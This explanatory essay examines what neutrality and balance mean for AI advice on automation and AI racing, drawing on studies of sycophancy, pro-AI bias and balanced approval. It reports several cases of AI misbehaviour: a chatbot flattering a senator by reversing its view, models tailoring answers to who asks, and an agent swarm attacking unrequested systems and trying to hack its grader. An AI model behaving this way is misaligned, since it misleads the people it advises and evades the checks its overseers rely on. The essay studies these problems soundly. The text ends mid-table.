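# Neutrality and balance requirements for AI advice on whether to automate or race

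## Why people ask for neutral AI advice on automation and racing

Governments, companies and private individuals now ask strategic questions of AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these questions are about AI itself, such as whether to hand a job or a class of decisions to machines (automation) or whether to build or adopt AI faster than a rival does (racing). The principal is the person or body that receives the advice and makes the decision. Many of these decisions are contested strategic choices, meaning that the stakes are high and informed people disagree about the facts, values or both. People ask for neutral advice on such choices because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question and the identity of the person asking, and because the company behind the model often sells what the principal is thinking of buying.

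US senator Bernie Sanders brought the first worry to a large audience on 19 March 2026, when he published a nine-minute video of himself questioning Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Carvão, 2026). Most of the conversation was about personal data, but Sanders also asked about a moratorium on AI data centres, where developers train and run their models. Claude first answered that a moratorium would buy time for safeguards, but that strict rules on data collection, with explicit consent and a right to deletion, might work better. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to stop such rules, and asked whether a moratorium made sense given that. Claude replied, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and endorsed the moratorium as "a pragmatic response".

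Six days later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for such a moratorium (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The chatbot hardly decided the matter. IBTimes UK noted that its second answer repeated almost word for word what Sanders had argued for months.

Sanders pushed Claude to change its mind, but he also gave it a reason, and the lobbying money he cited was real. IBTimes UK points to a $100 million commitment from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee opposing strict AI regulation. An adviser should reconsider when it learns that its preferred option cannot pass. But the same money could also block a moratorium, and Claude's answer didn't mention this. That omission is better evidence of sycophancy, a model's tendency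 to agree with its user, than the change of mind is.

Mike Masnick then showed how easily an interviewer can steer the model the other way. In Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets*, he told Claude in advance that he wanted to show how silly such interviews are, and Claude then criticised Sanders's leading questions. Masnick regards both interviews as worthless for policy, and points out that nobody knows whether Sanders's staff had primed the model as he had.

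Another claim soon circulated that Claude's answers depend on who is asking. Gizmodo reported that a user who claims to be Sanders gets an admission of massive data collection, while a user who claims to be Donald Trump gets reassurance. Gizmodo was relaying a 20 March post on X by Will Manidis and did not run the comparison itself. The post concerned data collection, not the moratorium. The comparison is anecdotal, because the article gives neither the prompts nor the number of times Manidis tried them.

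Controlled experiments point the same way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) randomised the identity that a user revealed in the prompt and found that models showed less liberal bias when the user was identified as conservative. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) independently varies two things that can cause this shift. The user may state an opinion, which the model moves towards, or give only a label, from which the model has to infer the user's likely opinion. Sycophancy also extends well beyond politics. A study in *Science*, reported by Fortune (2026), tested 11 leading AI systems and found some degree of sycophancy in every one.

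### Three models on whether to slow down

By September 2026 racing had split the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing part of the work of building the next generation of AI. Amodei fears that this loop, already under way, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

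Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, but Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) described a call for a "pause". The difference matters to anyone consulting a chatbot, because asking about pausing AI and asking about pacing it can get different answers about the same proposal.

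*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects many of the reactions, which did not divide neatly between supporters and opponents of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing and said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but left the details open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, wanted no new laws because he thought market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies in charge of it. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins"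 and that the critics were raising things that "won't happen". It also mentions a July letter in which 1,134 employees of AI laboratories asked the government to build the means to pace development.

This is partly a disagreement about facts. Trump and Amodei cannot both be right about what AI is likely to do, and Zuckerberg's position depends on whether liability and reputation restrain a company in a race. It is also partly a disagreement about who should decide, which no forecast will settle. Commercial interest doesn't reliably predict which side a party takes. Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down, but Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate, and he argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage. A model biased towards its maker's position could therefore lean towards speed or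 restraint.

On 17 September, the Korean news site inews24 asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether AI development should be slowed (안, 2026, *챗GPT·클로드·제미나이에 물었다..."AI 개발 늦춰야 할까?*). It asked each model for its own judgement instead of an answer fitted to the user. All three answers described the same problem, that AI's abilities are growing faster than the techniques for checking and controlling it, but their recommendations differed.

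OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recommended slowing the development or release of a frontier model, rather than all AI development, once the model's abilities clearly exceed people's capacity to evaluate, monitor and control it, and until that gap narrows. Claude Opus 5 supported slowing the frontier, on condition that there was independent verification and broad agreement. It acknowledged that a slowdown by only some companies or countries might achieve nothing or backfire. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro described a general slowdown as unrealistic and expensive. It proposed "differential acceleration", which means holding back the release of powerful autonomous systems that nobody has shown to be safe while speeding up safety research.

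In its answer, Sol wrote that it could not prove its independence from OpenAI's training, and that no language model could produce an opinion free of such influence. Opus 5 acknowledged that Anthropic's training may have shaped its values and ways of thinking. 안 reports no similar remark from Gemini.

Opus 5's answer resembles Amodei's position, and Sol's condition resembles OpenAI's stated aim of determining "when and how development should slow or stop". Gemini's answer fits its developer less well, since Hassabis had just endorsed Amodei's direction. But a single published answer from each model cannot separate the developer's influence from the wording of the prompt or from chance, and an industry source in 안's article cautions that the same question need not produce the same conclusion twice. The warnings don't help the principal much either, because they disclose that a tilt may exist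 without giving its direction or size. A minister who consulted only one of the three models would have received a recommendation that depended on which model it was.

### The adviser's stake in the answer

A developer earns money when people use its models, so a model's advice to automate is often indirectly advice to buy from its developer. Federal pressure for neutral models and developers' own standards mostly concern political viewpoints, so bias towards AI itself needs a separate test. One such developer standard is the "political even-handedness" that Anthropic described in a blog post, which Fortune (2025) covered.

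Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models. Four were proprietary (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and 13 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers wrote 100 requests that didn't mention AI, each asking for a top-five list of investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas. AI appeared in 88% of the proprietary models' lists and 75% of the open-weight models' lists. (The paper's introduction puts the proprietary rate at 1.7 times the open-weight rate, but these figures give about 1.2 times.) When AI appeared, its average rank was 1.2 in the proprietary models' lists and 1.8 in the open-weight models' lists. The proprietary models put AI first in every list of startup ideas.

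Those rates don't establish a bias, because AI may really have been an excellent field for a startup. Salaries allow a stricter test, since there is a true figure to compare with. Trabelsi and colleagues took wage records and matched AI job titles with other titles in the same occupation, place and industry. For each job they computed the percentage error in the model's guess:

error = (predicted salary − actual salary) ÷ actual salary × 100

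They then subtracted the average error on ordinary jobs from the average error on AI jobs. If a model guesses 5% too high for ordinary jobs and 15% too high for AI jobs, the difference is 10 percentage points, and the real pay advantage of AI jobs cannot explain it. The difference averaged 10.3 points for the proprietary models and 4.2 for the open-weight models. Claude had the largest difference, at 13.0, followed by GPT at 11.3, Gemini at 9.4 and Grok at 4.9.

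A later version of the paper, with 11 newer models, reports an average gap of 7.5 points. In an added experiment that comes closer to isolating the cause, the researchers changed only a job's title, from an ordinary one to an AI one. Predicted pay rose by 10.2%, which was about 7% more than the real difference in salaries would justify.

The cause is less clear. The researchers found that in the internal representations of 12 open-weight models, "Artificial Intelligence" lay closer on average than any other field to stock phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". It also lay closest to phrases such as "the most disappointing academic discipline". This seems to reflect AI's prominence in the models more than a favorable view of it. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible sources: training text full of enthusiasm about AI, instructions telling the model that it is an AI assistant,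 and tuning on human ratings that reward ambitious or agreeable answers. Any of these could produce the result without the developer intending it.

The study did not cover whether a ministry should automate a department or whether a company should race a competitor, so applying its findings to those choices is an inference. The concern is reasonable, because a model that overrates what AI jobs pay may also overrate what an AI system would save. The lean might not show when someone asks about AI policy directly. Claude had the largest salary gap in the January experiment, yet a later Claude model gave inews24 the clearest support for slowing down.

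### Why good intentions are not enough

A model's advice could push people towards delegation even if its developer had no commercial motive and built it with intent alignment, meaning that the model tries to do what its principal wants. In the simplest case, the model would make the same inflated estimates of AI's value that Trabelsi and colleagues measured.

An AI adviser could also accept a question's premise too readily. When Peter Kyle was the UK's technology secretary, he asked ChatGPT why AI adoption was "so slow" among small and medium businesses. Willison (2025) confirmed the wording with the *New Scientist* reporter who had obtained the records. According to *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025), ChatGPT gave him a ten-point list of barriers. That list is a helpful reply if adoption should be faster, as Kyle's question assumed, but he did not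 ask whether some of the firms were right to wait.

In a race, an adviser's loyalty is part of the problem. Two rival companies may each have an adviser that serves only its own company's goals. If each company expects the other to speed up, both advisers can sensibly recommend speeding up, even though both companies would prefer that neither did. Only an agreement that each side can check would change this, however well each adviser means towards its own company. That is why Amodei's plan starts with evaluators and moves on to coordination.

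The slowest route is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as they delegate. For example, a city council asks whether a model should draft decisions on benefit claims. Officials will still sign every decision and the drafts save time, so "yes" is good advice. A year later, officials are approving nearly every draft, and the council asks whether it can drop the signature for simple cases. "Yes" is defensible again. Some years on, the staff who knew how to judge a claim have left, and a council that wants to change its policy must first ask the model how the current policy works. Each answer was sound for the question asked, but the council never asked whether it wanted to become this dependent on the model.

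A fair reply is that councils have always relied on specialists and machines they only half understood, and that this one could keep a few trained assessors, test the model's decisions against theirs, and take the work back if it went badly. The worry is strongest where skills disappear quickly or where competitors punish anyone who reverses course. A careful adviser could mention the long-run drawbacks unprompted at the first step. Some principals would consider that candid, but others would think the AI model was lobbying them again, this time against automation.

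## Six things neutrality can mean

Neutrality covers at least six different demands, and an AI adviser that meets one of them can fail another. If one minister accuses the adviser of lobbying and another accuses it of dodging the question, both are complaining about a lack of neutrality, but they want opposite things from the adviser.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A minister asks an AI adviser whether to hand decisions on disability benefits to an AI system. The ministry has tested the system on 10,000 old claims for which a panel of senior assessors had worked out the right decision. The system got 7% wrong, while the ministry's ordinary assessors got 10% wrong. On the 2,000 claims that involved mental illness, however, the system got 15% wrong and the assessors 11%. The system would also cut the wait for a decision from months to days. Disability groups say people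 have a right to a human decision-maker when so much is at stake, however accurate the machine is. The company that built the adviser also sells the benefits system.

| Sense of neutrality | Definition | What the adviser would tell the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Reticence | The adviser withholds its own view and leaves the conclusion to the principal. | The trial results, the options and the objections, with no recommendation even if the minister asks for one |
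| Equal treatment | Each side gets the same space, effort and quality of argument. | The case for automating and the case against it, at the same length and equally well argued |
| Due weight | Each side gets attention in proportion to the evidence for it. | Mainly that the system makes fewer mistakes overall, with a clear warning that it makes more on mental illness |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities match how often the things predicted come true. | A probability, say 80%, that the system would make fewer mistakes than the assessors in its first year |
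| Equal approval | People on opposing sides approve of an answer to the same, highest attainable degree. | The answer that supporters and opponents of automation would rate equally, and as highly as possible |
| Independence | The advice does not shift with the developer's interests or with who is asking. | The same assessment that a disability charity would get, and the same one if a rival company sold the system |

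Reticence requires only that the adviser withhold its own view. The adviser still chooses which facts to include and in what order, so it can steer the minister by opening with the 7% and mentioning the 15% only near the end.

Calibration describes a track record, so nobody can judge it from a single forecast. If a calibrated adviser gives an 80% chance to each of a hundred events, about eighty of them should happen. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser may be of little use. Suppose 30% of government computer projects fail and the adviser gives every project a 30% chance of failure. Those forecasts would be calibrated, but they wouldn't help the minister judge whether this project was riskier than the others.

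Independence has a simple test, which is to change who is asking and see whether the answer changes. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this uniform neutrality and write it as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of background information, for instance about the user. The same test can check whether the answer depends on the developer's interests if K names the developer as the seller of the benefits system and L names a competitor. An adviser could pass both versions while telling everyone to automate everything, because independence doesn't rule out a one-sided answer.

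### Where the senses conflict

Equal treatment and due weight conflict whenever the evidence is lopsided. Suppose an opponent of automation says that the system makes more mistakes overall than the assessors do, and the trial contradicts this. The claim would still fill half of the discussion of accuracy under equal treatment, which would be false balance, but it would get only a sentence under due weight. However, no trial can measure how much a human decision-maker is worth to a claimant, so due weight can't determine how much space each side should get on that part of the question, and equal treatment is a reasonable fallback. A good answer to the minister's single question may therefore need both rules.

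The conflict between reticence and calibration is milder. A forecast of an 80% chance of fewer mistakes is an assessment, and the minister can see which option it favors. An adviser can meet both demands only if reticence applies to recommendations but not to forecasts. Under a stricter reading, the minister would not get the forecast, which may be the most useful part of the answer.

Equal approval can conflict with accuracy. Supporters of automation may dislike reading about the 15%, and opponents may dislike reading about the 7%. An answer that left out both figures could please both groups more but would leave the minister less informed.

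### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether the state should be similarly neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. They distinguish between a government's neutral intentions and the neutral effects of its policies.

Neutrality of aim means that the state must not do "anything intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", as John Rawls put it in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A comprehensive doctrine is a whole view of life and of right and wrong, such as a religion. Rawls thought his own theory of justice met this standard but not neutrality of effect, which forbids a policy that makes one way of life more successful than its rivals unless other policies make up the difference.

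Joseph Raz set a demanding standard of the second kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) explains and defends it. A neutral party must be able to affect the fortunes of both sides, must help or hinder them equally, and must act as it does because the effect is equal. If the effects are equal by accident, Raz calls this only "by-product neutrality". Raz also asked whether neutrality covers only people's chances of living by the ideals they already hold, or also their chances of adopting one ideal instead of another. The wider version matters more for an adviser, since advice works by changing what the principal believes.

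Each standard has a problem when an AI model gives the advice. Neutrality of aim is too easy to meet, because a developer that never intended its model to favour AI could still sell an adviser that pushes the minister towards automation. Neutrality of effect is too strict, because the adviser would violate it by mentioning the 15% error rate if that made the minister stop favouring automation. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that developers could train a model to leave people's opinions unchanged, but that such a model would have to hide or distort any good argument that might change them. When one side has better arguments, people should be able to find them persuasive. For the same reason, Stray doesn't treat a shift in opinion as proof of bias. In one 2024 experiment, conversations with several models made people up to two percentage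 points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, and whether that was objectionable depends on how the models persuaded them.

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, makes parallel objections about the state. A government could establish an official religion purely to strengthen public order, without judging the religion true or valuable. Its aim would count as neutral, although most people would regard the policy as clear favouritism. Neutrality of effect is instead too strict, because almost no policy meets it. Even basic freedoms make life harder for dull and unpopular communities, because they allow members to leave.

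Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, under which the state gives equal help to rival ways of life and accepts that the results may be unequal. He compares this to a philanthropist giving two worthy projects the same amount of money, rather than giving each whatever it needs to be equally successful. In another of Patten's examples, a town opens a field to any team sport on the same terms. The town has treated softball and cricket players equally, even though many residents want to play softball and too few want cricket to hold a game.

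Equal treatment by an adviser is close to this idea, and it also has the cricketers' problem. An adviser can state an error rate in one line but may need several paragraphs to show a reader the strength of the case for a human decision-maker. Giving both the same number of words could therefore weaken the case for the human.

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues apply Rawls's idea to AI developers and argue, partly on philosophical grounds, that no model can be fully neutral. Any response to a political question takes some position, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The middle ground between left and right is also a political position. Even silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a model was neutral, because the effects of an answer are uncertain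 and intentions are hard to observe.

The rest of the argument is technical. Models learn from text written by people with political views, and developers often tune them using the judgements of human raters, who have political views too. A model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a slanted answer to a minister who asks only once.

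The claim about silence is the most important one for advice. The philosopher Alan Montefiore illustrates it with an example that Iwasa retells. Two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. If he refuses, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. The father has been neutral in Raz's sense, but the younger child has good reason to call this unfair.

Raz goes further and doubts that anyone can say which act is the neutral one. Uruguay had no trade or other relations with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Withholding the commodity hurts that country, but starting to supply it during the war would break neutrality as most people understand it. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the situation we compare its conduct with, and Raz sees no rational ground for preferring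 one such baseline to another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replies that the right baseline is what the warring countries could reasonably have expected from outsiders. Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations differ with people's assumptions.

The benefits case has the same difficulty. An adviser's silence helps the opponents of automation if the ministry will keep its assessors unless somebody makes a case for change, but it helps the supporters if officials have already drafted the contract.

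An adviser with no values and no influence is therefore impossible, but some answers can still be more slanted than others, and the demand for neutrality can still be coherent. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, one that people adopt for reasons that are not neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. Similarly, a parliament might want AI advisers to be reticent because it believes that elected ministers should make the decisions. That belief is not politically neutral, but it is still a good reason for reticence.

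### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues want developers to get closer to neutrality even if they can't reach it. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", although Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate it. They propose eight techniques, four of which apply to a single answer.

Refusal means not answering. Avoidance means giving related information without addressing the question, such as telling the minister how many people claim disability benefits. Both are more drastic than reticence, since a reticent adviser can still lay out the evidence in full. Avoidance can also imply a position. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked how much to spend on schools and states only the current share of the budget, which may seem like an endorsement of that share.

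Another option is output transparency, in which the model gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted. For example, the adviser could recommend automation and add that its developer sells the automation system. Fisher and colleagues warn that models can still sway users who know about the bias.

The remaining technique for single answers is reasonable pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable views. Fisher and colleagues take the idea from Rawls and note that it is closely related to Overton pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues described in 2024. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time, and it requires an answer to include every view inside that window. This differs from equal treatment because the views need not get equal space and there may be many more than two.

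Including more than two views can matter a great deal, because an adviser that gave equal space to the camps for and against automating might never mention a better third option. The ministry could automate all claims except those that involve mental illness. On the trial's figures, the system would get 400 of the other 8,000 claims wrong and the assessors would get 220 of the 2,000 mental illness claims wrong. That makes 620 mistakes in 10,000 claims, or 6.2%, which is a lower error rate than either the system or the assessors would achieve alone.

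One objection is that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, a term Rawls deliberately left vague. Pluralistic answers also tend to be long, and they can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) created the OvertonScore, which measures the proportion of views inside the window that an answer includes, and tested it with 1,208 participants. A model can raise its score by adding more views, even if this makes the answer tedious to read.

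Fisher and colleagues list three techniques that concern a model's behaviour across many answers. Besides uniform neutrality, these are reflective neutrality, in which the model mirrors each user's leanings, and system transparency, in which the developer publishes what it knows about the model's biases. Reflective neutrality is an odd thing to call neutral, because it contradicts independence and a minister who already wanted to automate would hear only agreement.

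The last technique, neutrality through diversity, relies on a market of models with different biases. Users consult several and compare the answers, which would expose disagreements such as the one inews24 found when it asked three models about slowing down. The technique fails when the models share a bias, as the four proprietary models in Trabelsi and colleagues' salary test did.

Fisher and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. They rated uniform neutrality well on everything but the user's control, and each of the other techniques well on three of the five.

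They also checked which techniques four early-2025 models, all since replaced, used by default. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, whereas DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about universal human rights, even though the researchers wanted a straight answer to those questions. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and a small human check found only 75% agreement, so the percentages are uncertain.

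### Maximum equal approval

Equal approval needs a careful definition, because two groups that both hate an answer approve of it equally. Iwasa gives a numerical example of this problem. Three people want different amounts of some good, −4, 1 and 6, and no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa says that the state could come closer to neutrality by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. This is true only if closeness to neutrality is measured by the ratio between the distances. The largest difference between the distances is 5 when the state supplies 1, and 10 when it supplies 1,000. A sensible rule has to reward high approval as well as equal approval.

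Stray proposed such a rule informally in February 2025, as a way of putting numbers on Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave it a formal definition. Take a question x on which two groups disagree. For any answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the first group's approval and s₂(x, y) the second group's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The Pareto frontier, P(x), is the set of answers that nobody can improve for one group without making them worse for the other. The maximum equal approval answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

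y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose the adviser has four draft answers for the minister:

| Draft | Approval from supporters of automation | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Draft B has no gap, but both groups prefer C, so B is not on the frontier. A, C and D are on it, because switching from any of them to another draft makes at least one group less happy. C has the smallest gap of the three, so it is the maximum equal approval answer among these four drafts, though a fifth might do better.

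Other measures of the gap include the ratio of the two scores and a rule that maximises the lower score. If the frontier is continuous, and each group has some answer on it that it likes more than the other group does, then the frontier crosses the line s₁ = s₂ exactly once, and all three measures select that point. With only a handful of drafts, the measures can select different ones, although Stray and colleagues found that they rarely did in practice.

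### What the PARETO study found

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 divisive US issues, including abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. For each issue they used ten questions, nearly all adapted from real Reddit posts, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily loaded for one side. Each question got eight answers. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

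That made 1,600 answers. The 7,434 participants first stated their own position on four issues and then rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The resulting dataset is called PARETO. The scores below are averages over all 20 issues, and the last column gives the share of issues on which each type of answer was the maximum equal approval answer among the eight.

| Type of answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues won |
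|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Conservative perspective (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal perspective (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

Surprisingly, people rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer that took their own side, while they rated an answer that took the other side about 0.27 lower. Grok's row shows why the definition needs the frontier. Its default answers were almost perfectly even between the two sides, but they reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues, because other answers pleased both sides more. The balanced answers reached it on 17.

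Still, the average participant stopped short of agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response", since 0.75 means "agree" on this scale and 0.5 is the midpoint. The averages also hide drops in approval on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval dropped by 26% when the answer was balanced instead of written from their own side's perspective. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval dropped by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

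The balanced answers treated both sides equally, giving each one paragraph, so the study suggests that equal treatment is a fairly good way to get equal approval. It doesn't always work, since some other answer won on eight of the 20 issues. GPT 5.4 wrote every balanced answer, and other models might do better or worse. The study measured what people thought of an answer, not whether it helped them decide.

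Developers' own even-handedness tests mostly compare liberal and conservative slant, but Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on each issue. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty turned out to have little to do with the usual left-right divide. Opinions on automating benefits may not follow party lines either, so sorting people by issue suits questions about automation particularly well.

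### When both sides like a wrong answer

Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values. For example, they asked about support for carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. The minister's question is partly about values, but it also depends on error rates, and approval is a poor guide to error rates.

Suppose both camps believe the ministry's assessors rarely make mistakes. Supporters of automation want the system because it is fast, and opponents trust human judgement. An answer that repeated this belief about the assessors would annoy nobody. An answer that gave the true error rate, 10%, could embarrass the ministry's officials and weaken the opponents' case, so both groups might rate it lower. The false answer would then win under maximum equal approval.

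Stray and colleagues anticipate the objection that people can approve of an answer that isn't true. Their main reply, drawn from research into mediation, is that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people on all sides, and that one source everybody trusts is better than several rival sources, each trusted by one faction. In their data, people who approved of an answer were also more likely to trust the model and to want to use it again. They add that disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to believe, and that people will rate an answer lower if it misleads readers at their side's expense. They therefore hypothesize that the rule will push models towards accuracy, and leave testing this to future work.

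That expectation is plausible for errors that hurt one side and that the side can recognise, but it doesn't cover mistakes that both sides share. The study also gives some reason to doubt that raters check accuracy separately. Participants answered several questions about each answer, including whether it was fair and whether it was biased, and their responses correlated so strongly that Stray and colleagues treat them as one underlying attitude, which they call ideologically motivated approval. Earlier research on news similarly found that people's judgements of accuracy blend into a general impression.

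The reply about trust is more convincing, but only for part of the minister's question. No trial can establish whether claimants have a right to a human decision-maker. If people on both sides agree that the adviser has described that disagreement fairly, their agreement is probably the best test available. For the error rates, the ministry already has a better test in its 10,000 old claims. An adviser that kept everyone's trust by being vague about the error rates would probably lose it once claimants started to appeal.

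Someone also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing them by how many people hold a view instead of by how plausible it is. Under the method they favour, if an answer can include k positions and the population is n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people is guaranteed representation. If disability claimants and their families shared a view and made up a tenth of the population, they would be guaranteed a place only in an answer with at least ten positions. A two-sided answer could leave out the people the decision affects most.

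Claimants who did get a place would have as much say as a much larger group on the other side. Stray and colleagues offer this equal say as one reply to critics who say formal equality protects the powerful. They also argue that people often disagree about which side has the power, and that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other away. Neither argument fully answers the younger child in Montefiore's story. A ministry has officials, lawyers and a supplier to make its case whatever the adviser writes, but a claimant may have only the adviser.

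## Which questions count as contested when the facts are in dispute

A neutrality rule for AI advisers applies only to contested questions, so it needs a test of which questions those are. If the minister asks a question that isn't contested, such as whether the benefits system made fewer mistakes than the assessors in the trial, the adviser should say that it did.

Teachers have the same problem. They mislead a class if they present evolution as one opinion among several, and they abuse their position if they present a party's tax policy as the correct answer. Philosophers of education call teaching "directive" when the teacher aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false, and "non-directive" when the teacher aims to leave the question open. They have argued since the early 1970s about which questions should be taught each way.

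### Three tests from the classroom

The behavioural test, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971, counts a question as contested if a number of people disagree about it. The test is appealing because anyone can apply it by looking at who is arguing, but it counts too many questions as contested. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, mentions a 2014 case in which a Californian school asked eighth-graders to examine whether the Holocaust had happened. Bailey's test would permit this exercise because some people deny the Holocaust.

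The philosopher Robert Dearden rejected the test in 1981 because he thought it encouraged the idea that "what is true should be collapsed into what some group regards as true" (quoted in Anders and Shudak, *Criteria for Controversy*, 2016). Michael Hand, who developed Dearden's ideas, adds that a teacher who stays neutral wherever people disagree is teaching students that agreement, not evidence, justifies a belief.

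Under the political test, a moral question is contested if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights, don't settle it. Hand objects that the line between public and private values exists to limit what the state may force people to do, whereas teaching only gives advice. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to one of Hand's papers, illustrates this with healthy eating. The state shouldn't dictate what people eat, but schools are right to recommend vegetables. Anders and Shudak point out that the test's results also change with public attitudes. It would once have classed divorce as clearly wrong, later as controversial, and now as clearly acceptable. The test is also weak for advice on racing because democratic values can't settle factual questions, such as how many chips China has.

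Dearden preferred the epistemic test, under which a question is contested if people can hold opposing views on it and none of those views is "contrary to reason". He used "reason" to mean the knowledge and methods of checking that people have at a given time, so a question can stop being contested, as happened with questions about the far side of the moon. A question can also count as settled under this test while the public is still divided on it. In 2007 Hand argued that no rationally defensible argument shows homosexual acts to be wrong, and that teachers should therefore teach that they are acceptable, however many people disagreed. Hand was still defending the test in *Revisited* (2026).

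The main objection is that somebody has to judge which views are contrary to reason. The philosopher David Archard argued that sincere and careful people may never agree on which reasons are good. Hand replied that in practice they agree on most things. Bertucio finds this too optimistic about abortion or torture, where people disagree about the quality of each other's reasons. If Bertucio is right, the majority or the loudest people end up making the judgement, and the epistemic test becomes the behavioural test again.

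Bertucio's objection is much stronger for values than for facts. Two people who disagree about the size of a missile force can usually agree on what photograph would settle it. Tillson's *When to teach for belief* (2017) rejects Hand's main arguments but keeps the epistemic test for "momentous" claims, where believing something false does serious harm. Many of the facts behind automation and racing are momentous, so the epistemic test is the best of the three for them. It can't serve the same purpose for values, so an adviser has to separate the facts from the values before applying it.

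### Taking "should we race?" apart

Whether to race a rival involves several questions. Some depend on settled facts, which nobody can reasonably deny on present evidence. Others depend on open facts, where a true answer exists but the evidence allows more than one view. The rest are about values. The table sorts the parts of the American debate about racing China into these three groups, as of early December 2026.

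| Part of the question | Status | What neutrality asks for |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead or behind is the rival? | Settled that the US has far more computing capacity; open how far its models lead | Due weight for the first; for the second, a range that names the measure used |
| Would the rival slow down too? | Open, and partly dependent on what the principal does | Calibrated forecasts for each option |
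| Can people control stronger systems? | Open | Calibrated forecasts, and a plain statement of how thin the evidence is |
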